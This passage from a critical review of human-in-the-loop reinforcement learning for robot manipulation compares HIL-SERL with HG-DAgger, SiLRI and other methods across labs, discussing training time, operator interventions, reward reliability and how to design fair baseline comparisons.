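| Insert memory card | 1.5 hours | 32,000 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Install solid-state drive | 1 hour | 21,000 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 hours | 50,000 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clip USB cable in place | 1.25 hours | 28,000 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
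| Fit shelf's first side panel | 2 hours | 31,000 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Fit shelf's second side panel | 1.75 hours | 36,000 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Fit shelf's top panel | 1 hour | 18,000 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit car dashboard | 2 hours | 36,000 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand over object | 2.5 hours | 43,000 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit timing belt | 6 hours | 108,000 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 10,000 | 8% | – | – |
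| Flip object in pan | 1 hour | 25,000 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The timing-belt robot ran at ten steps a second and moved for only three of its six hours. Its episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so a person had to reset the belt at least 540 times.

The comparison with HG-DAgger kept the amount of human help roughly equal. Both methods had the same number of episodes, and the operators aimed for a similar number of interventions in each. HG-DAgger averaged 54% on its ten tasks. (The published average of 49.7% also includes the two tasks with behaviour cloning.)

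When Luo and colleagues replaced the corrections with a larger set of 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% on the pan task. Without any human data, the robot failed every time on all three tasks.

The same test included DAPG, an older method that pulls the policy towards demonstrations. Its success rate was 8% on the memory card, 18% on the dashboard and 72% on the pan. Luo and colleagues blame the pull towards demonstrations for keeping the robot close to imitation. But DAPG also had no corrections to learn from, so it is fairer to compare it with HIL-SERL trained on 200 demonstrations without corrections. DAPG did better than that version on the dashboard and worse on the other two tasks, so the test does not show that a policy constraint always hurts performance.

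The robot's starting position varied by at most 8 cm along any axis in these experiments. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the conditions extensively or test the robot in unstructured surroundings.

### The same program in other laboratories

HIL-SERL has since become a standard baseline, with very different results.

| Who ran HIL-SERL | Success rate | Training |
|---|---|---|
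| Luo and colleagues, its designers | 100% on 12 tasks | 1 to 6 hours |
| Wang and Wang | 100% on three tasks | 3.2 to 5 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | 10% to 85% on five tasks, average 58.0% | 23 to 143 minutes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 93%, 27%, 0% and 47% on four tasks | 40 to 65 minutes |
| Luo and colleagues, the *ReF-HIL* team | 0% to 16.7% on five tasks | *ReF-HIL* reached 90% in 18 to 63 minutes |
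| Teegavarapu and colleagues | Almost no learning in simulation | 8,000 to 12,000 steps |

Differences in training time explain much of the spread in results. Every task on which HIL-SERL's designers used corrections took at least 18,000 steps, more than Teegavarapu and colleagues allowed. HIL-SERL also failed to learn within 10,000 steps on Teegavarapu and colleagues' single-arm robot, which could not rotate its hand, so a large range of rotations cannot explain the failure. When they let the baselines run longer on one task, the success rates rose above a trivial level.

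But Liu and colleagues trained HIL-SERL for 143 minutes on moving a part between pegs, and it succeeded only 10% of the time. The task may just be hard, like the timing belt task. Their episodes could also last 400 steps, compared with 200 or fewer in the original experiments. With their discount factor of 0.98, a success 100 steps away is discounted to 0.13 and one 300 steps away to only 0.002, so slow successes give the critic very little to learn from at the start of an episode.

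Zhao and colleagues used a large workspace and allowed free rotation, which also put HIL-SERL at a disadvantage. They write that a restricted workspace is crucial for HIL-SERL but mainly a safety measure for SiLRI and HG-DAgger. Their comparison is useful to anyone who needs a robot to work in a large space, but it does not contradict the original HIL-SERL results.

Operators also differ in how they intervene. Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of interventions matters most for HIL-SERL and ConRFT, and wrote a procedure for all methods. The operator completes the task in the first three to five episodes, then lets the robot explore even after a serious mistake. If the mistake happens twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier the next time. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. They admit that people can't follow this procedure strictly.

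*ReF-HIL* benefits from takeovers that continue until the task is complete. If the operators often completed the task during HIL-SERL training too, they were intervening in a way that its designers warn against.

Different definitions of success affect the training curves more than the final scores. HIL-SERL counts assisted successes in its training curves, whereas Zhao and colleagues do not. HIL-SERL notes that counting them probably makes HG-DAgger look better than it was.

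Most of these low scores come from researchers presenting a rival method, who have more reason to tune it than the baseline. The original paper has the same weakness, since HIL-SERL's designers ran HG-DAgger themselves. Two of the teams compared the same three methods using the T-shaped block, which is the closest these studies come to a replication.

| Method | Zhao and colleagues, 15 trials | Luo and colleagues, 60 trials |
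|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 53% | 87% |
| HIL-SERL | 27% | 17% |
| SiLRI | 67% | 55% |

HIL-SERL came last in both laboratories, but HG-DAgger and SiLRI swapped ranks. HG-DAgger's score rose too much for chance in the trials to explain, while chance could explain the changes in the other two scores. The robots, operators and workspaces differed, so we cannot tell from the table what caused the reversal. SiLRI also scored 0% on two harder tasks in the *ReF-HIL* experiments, so HIL-SERL is not the only method to score low when tested by researchers proposing a competing method.

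### The first minutes and the later hours

Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the robot and task stay the same. They suggest that imitation gives results sooner, but learning from task reward gives better results later. In the SiLRI experiments, HG-DAgger led for the first ten minutes, then fell behind. It did better than HIL-SERL on all five *ReF-HIL* tasks, where training was short, but worse than HIL-SERL on all ten tasks in the original study, where training was mostly longer.

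In the original experiments, human interventions in HIL-SERL became shorter and rarer until they stopped, while those in HG-DAgger did not consistently decline. Stopping HIL-SERL early therefore means going through the period that demands the most human effort without getting the benefit.

The benefit of reinforcement learning varies by task. HG-DAgger already clipped the cable in 95% of trials, so reinforcement learning added five percentage points and saved three seconds per attempt. On the timing belt, it raised success from 2% to 100% but took six hours. People still learn faster than the robot. Zhao and colleagues note that an unskilled operator can learn to hang the Chinese knot by remote control in a few minutes, while the learning methods need at least an hour.

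Long training helps only if the reward is reliable. In SiLRI, an episode ends as soon as the reward program detects success. If that program wrongly reported success at 1% of steps, and the errors were independent, 63% of failed 100-step attempts would contain at least one false success. Real errors tend to cluster in similar images, so the true figure would differ.

Constraining the policy or shaping the value estimates can reduce the training time and human effort that reinforcement learning needs. SiLRI's imitation term shortened training on the trash bin task. In PACT's test on the block task, removing the corrected value targets raised the intervention rate by about 9 percentage points, and removing the extra actor loss raised it by about 13, so both parts saved human effort.

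### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

In the *ReF-HIL* experiments, Luo and colleagues matched many conditions across methods, including the cameras, the robot's possible movements and the preparation budget, although computing speed limited how many updates each method could complete. Equal conditions can still favour one method. A short training limit, for example, favours a learner that starts quickly over one that keeps improving for hours. Experimenters could avoid choosing a single limit by training each method until it stops improving and plotting autonomous success against both supervision time and human-controlled steps.

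Experiments need to control for the operators as carefully as for the robots. In their simulated tasks, Teegavarapu and colleagues had each operator train every method, so that differences between people aren't mistaken for differences between methods. A stricter experiment would randomise the order of the methods, because operators improve with practice. It would also hide which method is running and repeat each training run.

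Experimenters need to check that a baseline works before comparing other methods with it. For HIL-SERL, they could try to reproduce a published result, such as inserting a memory card after an hour and a half of training. If the robot failed, a low score on a new task might be due to the installation or the operator rather than the method. If it succeeded, they could enlarge the workspace or shorten the training, one change at a time, to see which change causes the failure.
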